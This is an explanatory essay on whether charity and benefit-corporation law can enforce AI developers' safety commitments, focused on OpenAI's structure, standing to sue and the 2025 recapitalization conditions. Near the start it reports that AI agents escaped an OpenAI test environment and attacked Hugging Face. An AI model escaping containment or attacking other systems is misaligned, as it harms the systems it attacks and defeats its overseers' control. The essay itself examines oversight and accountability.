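# Charity law and benefit-corporation law as ways to enforce AI safety missions

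## Charitable purposes, benefit corporations and AI safety commitments

American charity law and benefit-corporation law both tie an organization to a public aim in its founding documents. A charity exists only to pursue that aim, while a benefit corporation is a business whose directors must weigh a named public benefit alongside stockholders' profit. Two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable current systems, use these forms. OpenAI's business, which makes ChatGPT, is a benefit corporation controlled by a charity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a benefit corporation.

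Frontier developers also publish safety commitments, in which they promise to test a model for dangerous abilities or to hold it back until protections are ready. If a developer breaks such a promise, whether the law that binds it to a mission can make it comply depends on who has standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) and on what a court or regulator could order.

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.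 According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

Bonta's office also supervises charities, and the complaint names one, the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant. But the two statutes in the complaint's caption deal with unfair business practices and public nuisances, so Bonta could have brought the same claims against a company with no mission.

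### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards they require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework differ in detail but work in much the same way. The developer picks a handful of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and for each one describes the level of ability at which ordinary precautions no longer suffice. It undertakes to test its models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards ready before releasing the model, and at the highest levels before continuing to build it. Some safeguards stop customers from misusing a model or thieves from copying it. Others, such as monitoring and sealed test environments, guard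 against harmful actions by the model itself.

A framework also specifies who decides. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the charity's board, can make the final decision. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the SSC has the power to halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release."

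The thresholds in an AI developer's safety commitments leave much to judgment, the developer's own staff do much of the measuring, and its leaders can revise the commitments. A breach can therefore be clear, such as a skipped test, or open to dispute, such as a generous interpretation of a result.

### A charity's purpose and its property

A charity's purpose clause is the part of its founding document that states what the organization is for. For example, the 1931 certificate of the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family charity, committed it to operate "exclusively for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes." OpenAI's founders set up OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity, including through safe development. A mission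 this broad can still be charitable. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, California courts interpret "charitable purpose" very broadly and accept purposes "beneficial to the community" as well as those related to poverty, education, religion and health.

The clause has force because California law treats a charity's assets as irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes. Directors may dissolve the corporation, but they cannot take its assets back. According to the California Department of Justice's summary of nonprofit transactions, the assets must pass to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes, and the directors must first go to the attorney general or a court. Founders cannot avoid this by operating without a nonprofit corporation or a tax exemption, because anyone in California who solicits charitable funds is responsible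 for them as a trustee.

This rule drew regulators into OpenAI's restructuring. When Bonta decided in October 2025 not to oppose it, he cited concessions that would ensure "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and added that OpenAI would prioritize safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Protecting assets is familiar work for a charity regulator. Enforcing safety is less familiar, because the rule on assets fits a director who pockets the money much better than one who spends it recklessly on what the charity exists to build.

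### What directors owe

The law addresses that second kind of conduct through the duties of the people in charge. A charity's directors owe it a duty of care, which requires them to act as an ordinarily prudent person would in their position, including by making reasonable inquiries. At an AI developer, that would presumably mean asking to see the test results before approving a release. Directors also owe the charity a duty of loyalty, so they must put its interests ahead of their own and may do business with it only on terms that are fair to it. They can be personally liable if they breach either duty. Trustees' guidance at Cal State LA links loyalty to the mission: "The best interests of a nonprofit corporation are its charitable purposes."

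Some courts add a third duty, obedience to the purpose. A New York court named it in a 1999 case about a hospital board that wanted to sell its hospital, calling it "axiomatic" that a charity's board must ensure that the organization carries out its mission. According to a lawyer's column in Modern Healthcare, the duty of care is largely about procedure, whereas the duty of obedience concerns the substance of a decision, so a board that studied the question and voted properly can still lose if its decision does not further the purpose. The American Law Institute, a body of jurists who write influential summaries of the law, left the term out of its draft principles for nonprofits, according to the outline *Nonprofit Governance*.

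In Delaware, where OpenAI's charity is incorporated, ordinary corporate law mostly governs a charity's directors. But the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that they also have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers. Otherwise, judges will not second-guess the wisdom of a decision that looks valid on its face.

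The Kirby foundation's certificate required at least three members, who elect its directors. Fred Kirby II, the founder's grandson, served as the only member for eleven years. He then secretly appointed his wife and four children, and together they voted his three siblings off the board. The judges agreed that eleven years was too long and thought that a timely suit to make him appoint members would have succeeded. But they left him in office because he had by then filled the vacancies and nobody had proved that the foundation lost money or that he gained any.

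A broken safety framework makes a harder case in one respect, because a framework is only a policy, whereas Kirby ignored a rule in the certificate itself. A plaintiff would have to show that ignoring the policy threatened the purpose, and the board could answer with its own reading of the purpose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have already published such a reading. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes their belief that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed." A board that holds this view can defend an early release as service to humanity, but it would struggle to defend an attack on another company's servers that way.

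If a plaintiff does get that far, charity law has a strong remedy, because courts can remove directors. In an ordinary company, as the Delaware Supreme Court observed, judges generally let stockholders decide who is fit to be a director, but in a charity the courts have "the power and the duty to remove a faithless fiduciary from office."

### Who speaks for people nobody can name

Stockholders can sue over their company, and the beneficiaries of a family trust can sue its trustee, but a charity serves a broad part of the community, so usually no particular person's money or rights are at stake when it strays from its purpose. The common law therefore made the attorney general responsible for enforcement, following English practice, in which the Crown's law officer went to court to have a charity properly run. In California, the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising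 charities, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Updated Guide for Charities* (2024), and a few insiders, such as a charity's directors, may also sue.

Beneficiaries whom nobody can identify cannot consent to a doubtful transaction. The Kirby judges said the attorney general cannot consent or refuse on their behalf, because he "represents the beneficiaries but he is not himself a beneficiary." He may challenge the transaction, and a court decides.

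OpenAI is an extreme case of this arrangement, because the Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries whom its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents as "all of humanity." One official, elected by the voters of a small state, must therefore hold a global technology company to its promise to everyone. A ChatGPT user in Ohio or Lagos is in theory a beneficiary but has no obvious way to enforce that promise in person.

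### Benefit corporations beside charities

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Under the general rules of the Delaware Code, an ordinary company's charter need only state that the company will engage in "any lawful act or activity." Under the Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute does not rank the three. Directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance.

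The charity column below follows California's guide and the Kirby decision; the PBC column follows the Delaware statute.

| | Charity | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Nobody; it has no stockholders and cannot distribute profits | Stockholders, who can take dividends and sell their shares |
| What directors must pursue | The charitable purpose | A balance of stockholders' money, the interests of those affected and the stated benefit |
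| Who can enforce | The attorney general, and insiders such as directors and members | Stockholders with at least 2% of the shares (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less) |
| Assets on exit | Must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes | Stay with the company and its stockholders; the statute has no asset lock |

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a company "required to advance its stated mission." This overstates the statutory duty, which is to balance that mission against other interests that can outweigh it.

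"Public benefit corporation" means different things in California and Delaware. Under the California code section in Epsten's *Corp. Code §5060. Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation*, it is short for "nonprofit public benefit corporation," which is a charity. The *Guide for Charities* uses the short name on almost every page. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. California also has a for-profit form, called a "benefit corporation," and the California Department of Justice warns that these companies answer to their shareholders and lack the attorney general oversight that charities have. OpenAI Group PBC does business from San Francisco but is a PBC in the Delaware sense.

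### Which developers these laws reach

OpenAI comes under both bodies of law. The OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is a charity that controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The two have the same mission, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*. When the 2025 recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion that day according to Fortune, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%. The Foundation controls the Group through special voting rights that let it alone appoint the Group's directors and replace them at any time. One of the conditions Jennings set also changes the directors' ordinary balancing duty. On safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

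Anthropic is a Delaware PBC that no charity controls. Instead, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware trust, has the power to elect directors. Naming a public benefit in its charter does not subject Anthropic to the kind of charity supervision that Jennings and Bonta exercise over the OpenAI Foundation.

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, started as a benefit corporation and had given up the status by May 2024. Outsiders were slow to notice. A year later Fortune (2025) still counted xAI among the public benefit corporations, and so did OpenAI, one of its direct competitors, when it explained why it had chosen the same form.

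Meta and Alphabet's subsidiary Google are ordinary business corporations. No charity controls them, and neither has a PBC's balancing duty. If Google broke its Frontier Safety Framework, an attorney general would have no charitable purpose to invoke, and Google's stockholders would have no public benefit to enforce. Anyone who wanted to act would need a law that applies to every business, the kind Bonta also chose for OpenAI.

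## Who may sue to enforce a charity's purpose

The common law left enforcement to the attorney general. Judges and legislators have since allowed a few other people to sue, and how many depends on the state. California has a written list of who may sue. In Delaware, a judge ruled in 1979 that the attorney general's power is "exclusive."

*California Corporations Code section 5142* lists who may sue to stop or repair a breach of charitable trust. The list includes the charity itself, a member acting on its behalf, an officer, a director and the attorney general. It also includes a relator, who is a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name, and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. (A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if the charity stops using it as agreed.) Employees, customers and the general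 public are not on the list.

### The attorney general

An attorney general needs no personal stake to sue. California's *Government Code section 12598* lets the office use a wide range of laws to supervise charities, including the chapter on unfair competition, which Bonta used against OpenAI in November. He generally has ten years after a breach to sue, under *Government Code section 12596*. A court can make the charity and the individuals he names pay his reasonable legal fees and the cost of outside experts. Recovering the cost of experts could matter a good deal in a suit against an AI developer, because it takes specialists to judge whether a company ran its safety tests properly. If the court finds his suit frivolous, it can award the charity its costs.

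The attorney general is usually involved even when someone else sues. Private plaintiffs on the California list must notify the attorney general, who may then join the case. In *Trustees of the New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), the Delaware Supreme Court repeated the state's general rule that the attorney general is "usually a necessary party" to any suit over how trustees run a charitable trust.

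### Directors who sue their own board

In 1961 the board of a California college that trained osteopaths voted to turn it into a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop the other 23. The state's attorney general, who had already reviewed the plan, concluded that it "would not be detrimental to the public interest" and declined to let the three trustees sue on the state's behalf as relators.

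Justice Traynor wrote for the California Supreme Court in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) that the attorney general was wrong to ask whether the college's change of purpose would benefit the public. A charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, so a change that benefits the public can still be a breach. An attorney general could easily make the same mistake with an AI developer by excusing a hurried release because the company is good for the state's economy. Under *Holt*, the attorney general should ask whether the release serves the charity's purpose.

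The court let the three trustees sue. Traynor reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of misconduct, and may be too busy to act on it unless the public harm is serious. A charity's trustees are few, already have a duty to manage it, and are the people most likely to notice misconduct. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that a charity's board acts by majority and that the legislature had told only the attorney general to correct departures from a charity's purpose. The legislature settled the point in 1978 with a statute that lets directors sue.

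A board that cannot stop a director from suing may still be able to force the director off the board. Debra Turner sued four fellow directors of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in May 2017 over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. That November, the four nominated and seconded one another for reelection but left her out. The lower courts then threw out her case by analogy to business corporations, where a shareholder who no longer owns shares generally can't continue a suit on the company's behalf.

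The California Supreme Court unanimously reinstated Turner's suit. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) noted that the shareholder statute covers suits that someone has "instituted or maintained," whereas a charity's director need only "bring an action," and Turner was a director on the day she brought hers. Guerrero also thought shareholders were a poor comparison. A shareholder who sells their shares loses the only interest that justified the suit, but most charity directors are unpaid and join because they care about the cause or knew the founder. And if losing the seat ended the case, directors accused of wrongdoing could end it themselves by voting the accuser out.

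The ruling does not depend on why the director left, so a director who resigns after filing may also continue the suit. A director who leaves before suing does not qualify under the California statutes, which require the plaintiff to be a director when the suit begins. But the American Law Institute's restatement of charity law, as Guerrero describes it, allows a former director to begin a suit if she lost her seat because she tried to deal with the harm.

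Section 5142 may not help a director of the OpenAI Foundation, because it is part of California's nonprofit code and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. Courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes inside a corporation, so a judge might refuse to let a Foundation director sue under section 5142.

Delaware law is less favorable to suits by directors. In *Schoon v. Smith*, a director of a business corporation sued his fellow directors on the company's behalf. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, dismissed the suit because state law "does not recognize the right of a director, acting in that capacity, to sue," and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. A charity's director could reply that a charity, unlike a business, has no stockholders who can sue instead. That seems a good argument, but she would have to persuade a Delaware judge.

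### Donors

Howard Hughes founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in Delaware in 1953 and made himself its sole trustee. He died in 1976 without naming a successor. Two members of the executive committee took control, and in 1978 the committee amended the institute's certificate of incorporation to abolish the office of trustee. Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, who represented Hughes's estate in Delaware, sued together to have a trustee appointed.

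In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), Chancellor Marvel dismissed Lummis and let the attorney general's claim proceed. Hughes's powers as trustee had no monetary value and did not pass to his estate. A donor who has given up all interest in the money has no say in how the charity uses it, and neither do his heirs. Lummis also invoked visitation, an old doctrine that let a founder's heirs inspect a charity and correct its management, but Marvel held that it no longer applied. He quoted a treatise warning that heirs may be indifferent to a charity, or hostile to it for taking the family's money. He also called the attorney general's power exclusive in this case.

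A dead founder's estate is a rather weak plaintiff. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation was a stronger one because it was a donor that still existed and had a specific complaint. It gave the University of Bridgeport $250,000 for scholarships in medical education, which the university spent on nursing students. The university closed its nursing school in 1991, and the foundation alleged that the university then put the money into its general budget.

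In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that a donor who has completed a gift cannot enforce its conditions unless the donor expressly kept a right in the property, such as a right to take it back or send it elsewhere. Connecticut had adopted a model law on endowments that lets a donor consent to loosening a restriction. The foundation, which was the donor, argued that a right to consent must include a right to object. The court disagreed, partly because of tax law. A donor can deduct a gift only after permanently giving up "dominion and control" over it, and the model law's drafters did not want donors to look as though they still controlled their gifts. A donor who wants the deduction therefore has a reason not to keep the right needed to sue.

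Two judges dissented. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rethinking Who Can Sue a Charity* quotes their complaint that the majority let a charity double-cross a donor "with impunity unless an elected attorney general does something about it."

A New York appeals court reached the opposite result in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). It let a donor's widow, acting for his estate, sue to enforce the terms of his gift to a hospital for treating alcoholism. A donor's family may therefore be able to sue in New York, although Lummis could not in Delaware.

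California falls between the two because the California Legislature's list includes a "contractual" interest. A donor whose signed agreement contains conditions might qualify, but one who clicked a donate button almost certainly would not. Elon Musk argued that his early gifts to OpenAI carried binding conditions of this sort.

Delaware does let donors go to court in one situation. A few months before Marvel's ruling, the Delaware General Assembly (1979) provided that a trust's creator, or "any interested person or organization," may ask the Court of Chancery to redirect a charitable trust to a use as close as possible to the original one. But this procedure is for adapting a purpose that no longer works, so it would be of little use to a donor who thinks the purpose is fine and the board is ignoring it.

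### People with a special interest

According to Traynor, most states that had considered the question by 1964 let trustees sue, along with other people who had a "sufficient special interest" in the charity. That exception can be hard to satisfy. New York's version comes from a 1985 case about a foundation set up for the employees of certain companies. Farrell Fritz's *Court Decides Issue Of Standing To Participate In Cy Pres Proceeding* explains that someone who is merely a possible beneficiary cannot sue, but a particular group can if, for example, its members are entitled to preference when the charity distributes money.

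People who feel close to a charity often cannot sue to enforce its purpose. A Connecticut trial judge dismissed a suit against Yale by students, alumni donors and an heir of a trust's founder, according to CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust* recounts that a Pennsylvania trial judge dismissed a case brought by the school's alumni association. Members of the general public have an even weaker claim. In *Pratt v. Security Trust & Savings Bank*, Roth (1936) considered a suit that Los Angeles residents brought as members of the public over a trust in Griffith J. Griffith's will. Traynor later cited the case for the rule that such beneficiaries cannot enforce a trust themselves.

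The special-interest exception is nearly useless for enforcing OpenAI's purpose, because no group has a better claim than any other to a charity for all of humanity. Nurses could claim a special interest in a scholarship fund for nurses, and neighbors could claim one in a town park, but the broader a charity's purpose, the harder it is for anyone in particular to show such an interest.

### Suing in the state's name

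A person not on the list can ask to become a relator. In California, according to Guerrero, the applicant must show the attorney general why the case should be brought in the name of the people and must serve the application on the proposed defendant. The defendant then has 15 days to oppose it and can file its own sworn account of the facts.

An applicant granted relator status must post a $500 undertaking and provide guarantors for all the costs of the case. It is uncertain whether a relator who wins can recover attorney's fees, so even a successful suit may cost the relator money. The attorney general may rewrite the complaint, must approve any later changes and receives a copy of every paper in the case. He can take the case over or drop it at any stage. A relator appears unable to seek a director's removal, because the removal statute lists only directors, a sufficient number of members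 and the attorney general.

The relator process therefore does little for someone whose complaint is that the attorney general won't act. It can help when he is sympathetic but short of time or money, though it takes up his office's time too. In *Turner*, the state's lawyers opposed pushing ousted directors into this process because the rules call for the office to take an active part in every such case, or at least monitor it (Bonta, Ibanez and colleagues, 2022, *Amicus Curiae Brief of the California Attorney General*).

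### Why the rule is narrow, and whether it should be

The usual defense of the narrow rule is that a charity's beneficiaries are too numerous and change too often to be given the right to sue. The treatise that Marvel quotes predicts "unreasonable and vexatious litigation" if any member of the public who felt qualified could sue, and adds that hardly anyone could prove that the charity would certainly have helped them. Each suit would also cost the charity money it should spend on its purpose. A single official can weigh complaints and bring the ones that deserve a hearing.

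This worry is reasonable in OpenAI's case, because its beneficiaries include its competitors, people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go faster. If all of them could sue, the Foundation might have to defend every release and every delay in court.

The objection to relying on the attorney general alone is that the office may not act. Bonta and colleagues told the court that their office supervised more than 100,000 registered charities, with about $854 billion in assets, and that "working alone" it could not reasonably investigate every allegation. As Guerrero notes, the appeals court that ruled against Turner also conceded that political concerns can discourage an inquiry into respectable trustees. Attorneys general in California and Delaware are elected, and a charity that controls one of the most valuable companies in the world is likely to have influential supporters.

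The fear of harassment is a weak objection to letting directors sue. They are few, any damages go to the charity, and they can't get their legal fees paid unless they win. Guerrero relied on all of these points to reject the harassment argument in *Turner*, and that seems right. None of them supports letting the public sue, since members of the public are numerous and have no duties to the charity.

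The complaint about overstretched offices also applies less to OpenAI than to a small family foundation. Bonta and Jennings both negotiated conditions with OpenAI in 2025, and Bonta has since sued it. A more serious difficulty is that regulators depend on others for information. The evidence that a developer skipped a test or ignored a warning is in the developer's own files, and the people who read those files are mostly employees, whom neither state lets sue on the charity's behalf.

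### Four people with the same complaint

Suppose OpenAI releases a model without running a test that its Preparedness Framework requires, and the model then damages another company's systems. A safety researcher at OpenAI, a small donor, the damaged company and a director of the OpenAI Foundation all want to sue.

The donor is the least likely to be allowed to sue. Years ago she gave the charity $50, signed nothing and kept no right to the money. She could not sue under *Herzog* or *Wier*, and she has no contract that would put her on California's list of who may sue. Like anyone else, she can write to the attorney general.

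The researcher probably knows more than the others. Section 5142 lets a charity's own officers sue, but he works for OpenAI Group, a separate company. He could apply to be a relator, but he would have to serve the application on the people he accuses, so his employer would learn his name before he had permission to sue. He would also take on the costs. If he owns OpenAI shares, the 2% threshold for benefit-corporation suits will almost certainly prevent him from bringing one. His most practical course is to take what he knows to Bonta or Jennings, who can sue without anyone's permission.

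The damaged company can sue for its own loss without needing standing under charity law. The court would consider who caused the damage and what it cost, but the company could not ask a judge to hold the Foundation to its purpose. The case might end with a payment and no change to how OpenAI tests its models.

The director has the best claim to represent the mission in court. If a California court let her use the state's list, she could sue without the attorney general's consent, ask the court to remove her colleagues for serious breaches of duty, and continue the case if they voted her off the board. She would have trouble undoing the release. A California court may cancel or block a contract only if every party to it is in the case and none of them paid in good faith without knowing of the restriction, so customers who had already bought access to the model could well be protected. In Delaware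 she might not be allowed to sue, because *Wier* and *Schoon* both weigh against it. There she would do better to persuade a majority of the board, since the Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors without a lawsuit, or else to take her evidence to Jennings.

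## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta had unusual leverage over OpenAI in 2025. The company wanted to exchange one kind of ownership interest in its business for another, which it called a recapitalization, and its investors needed to know that neither official would sue to stop it. Both agreed not to object, and in return OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions, several of them on safety.

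### From capped profits to ordinary stock

As a pure nonprofit, OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees. Training large models costs billions, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the charity, which also managed the subsidiary. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the companies in this structure, opens with a warning to investors that the duty to the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit."

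In late 2024 OpenAI planned to end this arrangement. Jennings opened a review on October 9, after news of the plan came out, and OpenAI announced the details in December. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the charity would own some of its shares and fund work in health care, education and science. The charity's new role had no stated connection to AI safety.

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain urged both attorneys general to stop the plan. The same month, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for the change.

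Ten days later, OpenAI's outside lawyers explained the new plan to Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The charity would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. But the lawyers described the directors' duty as the usual balancing duty of a Delaware PBC and did not mention any rule that safety decisions must ignore profit. Bonta and Jennings apparently won that rule in the five months of talks that followed.

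During those months the two officials also treated safety as a matter of charity law. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission." Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes the letter. OpenAI gave formal notice of the deal on October 10 and 13, and on October 28 both officials announced they would not object.

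### What the two offices could have done

Bonta and Jennings probably had no veto over the recapitalization. California has a statute on sales of nonprofit hospitals, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that it does not apply to an AI company. Either official would have had to sue and persuade a judge to block the deal.

Jennings could have relied on *Kirby*, under which a charity may not do anything that poses a palpable threat to its goals. *Not For Private Gain* argued that giving up control of the business was such a threat. Bonta's authority was less certain because the charity is a Delaware corporation. EyesOnOpenAI's petition, which the San Francisco Foundation posted, argues that he has authority because OpenAI built up its assets in California, does most of its work there and has almost no contact with Delaware.

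In May, with talks going well, OpenAI's lawyers declined to debate how far Bonta's authority went or whether Delaware law should apply instead. In October the charity signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU. One of its introductory recitals lists the charity among the out-of-state nonprofits that California's charity-supervision law covers. OpenAI would now find it awkward to argue that the law does not cover the charity, though the recital does not settle the question for every future case.

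Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI. The company's lawyers told Bonta that recent investors had made their funding conditional on a quick restructuring. According to Obsolete, SoftBank had only just approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment when the deal closed.

Bonta was also under pressure. Obsolete cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if they did not get their way, although Altman wrote after the deal that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if sued. Six of the MOU's nine recitals concern OpenAI's ties to California, including its jobs and tax payments. Under *Holt*, none of that is relevant to whether the recapitalization served the charity's purpose. Even the promise in paragraph 1 to keep both headquarters in the state is subject to the boards' ability to advance the mission and their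 duties under Delaware law.

A spokesman for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state seldom intervenes at this level, and usually does so over nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025). Her office hired a New York law firm, Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, and the investment bank Moelis to help.

### Control through Class N shares

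The Foundation's special voting rights come from its Class N stock. Under paragraph 2 of the MOU, the Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as it holds this stock.

Paragraph 7 protects that control. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines or the part of its charter that states the mission;
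- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or give other stock a vote on directors (with an exception for some Class B shares);
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder in particular.

The word "sole" in paragraph 2 applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI Group's charter also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though other stockholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worried that investors could use this vote to remove directors they think care too much about the mission.

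That would have been hard to do when the deal closed. If every share carries one vote, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of the votes that the Foundation did not hold, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacement. But the other stockholders would need a smaller percentage of their votes if OpenAI Group sells more stock and the Foundation's 26% stake shrinks.

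A larger gap is that the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares whenever it chooses. Paragraph 3 makes the two organizations' missions identical, but it has a similar weakness, because the charity's mission need only remain the same "as of the Recapitalization." If the board later rewrote that mission, Bonta would have to rely on the ordinary rule that a charity's assets stay dedicated to their original purpose.

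### Safety decisions and the SSC

Paragraph 8 describes the mission-only rule for safety and security issues, which Jennings also required. On those issues, OpenAI Group's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest", so they may weigh the interests of employees, customers or others the company affects only as part of the mission. The rule is in the company's charter, so it binds the directors whether or not they signed anything with Bonta.

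The paragraph does not define "safety and security issues," but it does include everything that members of the SSC do in that role. A vote on whether to release a model would therefore be covered if the committee takes it up. Other decisions are harder to classify. For example, the directors might treat the amount of computing power given to safety research as a budget question. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly extend to decisions such as lobbying.

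Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC on the Foundation's board instead of moving it to the company's. The Foundation and OpenAI Group must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with practice before the deal. Bonta receives a copy of the contract. The public has less information about the committee's powers, which come from a board resolution of September 15, 2024 that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal.

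Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require safety measures or halt a release even where the risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, if a model's test scores fell just below the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards, the SSC could still stop the release, perhaps because it doubted the tests.

Paragraph 11 lets the SSC stop a dangerous model but does not require it to, so the power makes OpenAI stricter only if the committee uses it. The MOU also does not require OpenAI to have a safety framework, follow it or keep its current thresholds. If the SSC approved a release that broke the framework, Bonta could not win just by showing that it did. He would have to argue that the committee had considered something other than the mission or had neglected its duties. Paragraph 12, under which OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to protect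 teenagers and others, is too vague to add much.

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain doubted that they could oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. Paragraph 13 could help, because it lets the Foundation use OpenAI Group's models, research and employees free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much it needs. A determined SSC could use this right to have its own tests run, although the MOU does not mention that use.

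Under paragraph 4, OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the document one of the "key concessions." Not For Private Gain welcomed it but noted that the commitment doesn't bind OpenAI Group because it isn't in the company's legal charter.

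### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Most of the people who could fire the company's directors were therefore company directors themselves. Not For Private Gain called the firing power "effectively meaningless" if these shared directors put the company first.

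Paragraph 10 keeps the SSC's chair off the company's board but lets him attend its meetings and see the information it receives. Paragraph 14 requires at least one more "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year (by late October 2026). The Foundation can comply by taking an existing director off the company's board. Not For Private Gain wanted it to appoint someone new with expertise in overseeing AI safety.

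Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer give the training. The compliance officer seems an odd choice to teach directors when to overrule the company, since the officer works for the company.

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides which directors qualify. Obsolete cites research by two watchdog groups on three directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could profit from its work. If a stricter standard excluded those three, and Altman as an employee, only four of the eight directors would be independent, one short of a majority.

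Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was less worried about the overlap. He pointed out that the Foundation's directors still owe a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. That is a fair point, but they can enforce it only after someone finds out that a director put the company's interests ahead of the mission.

### Reports, meetings and 21 days' notice

Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. This goes beyond Delaware law, which does not require PBCs to report to the public. But the company decides what to put in the report, and the paragraph does not mention safety tests or incidents.

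Paragraph 18 gives Bonta's office a more direct source of information. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information" about its operations. These meetings could partly make up for the regulators' dependence on insiders if Bonta's staff know what to ask.

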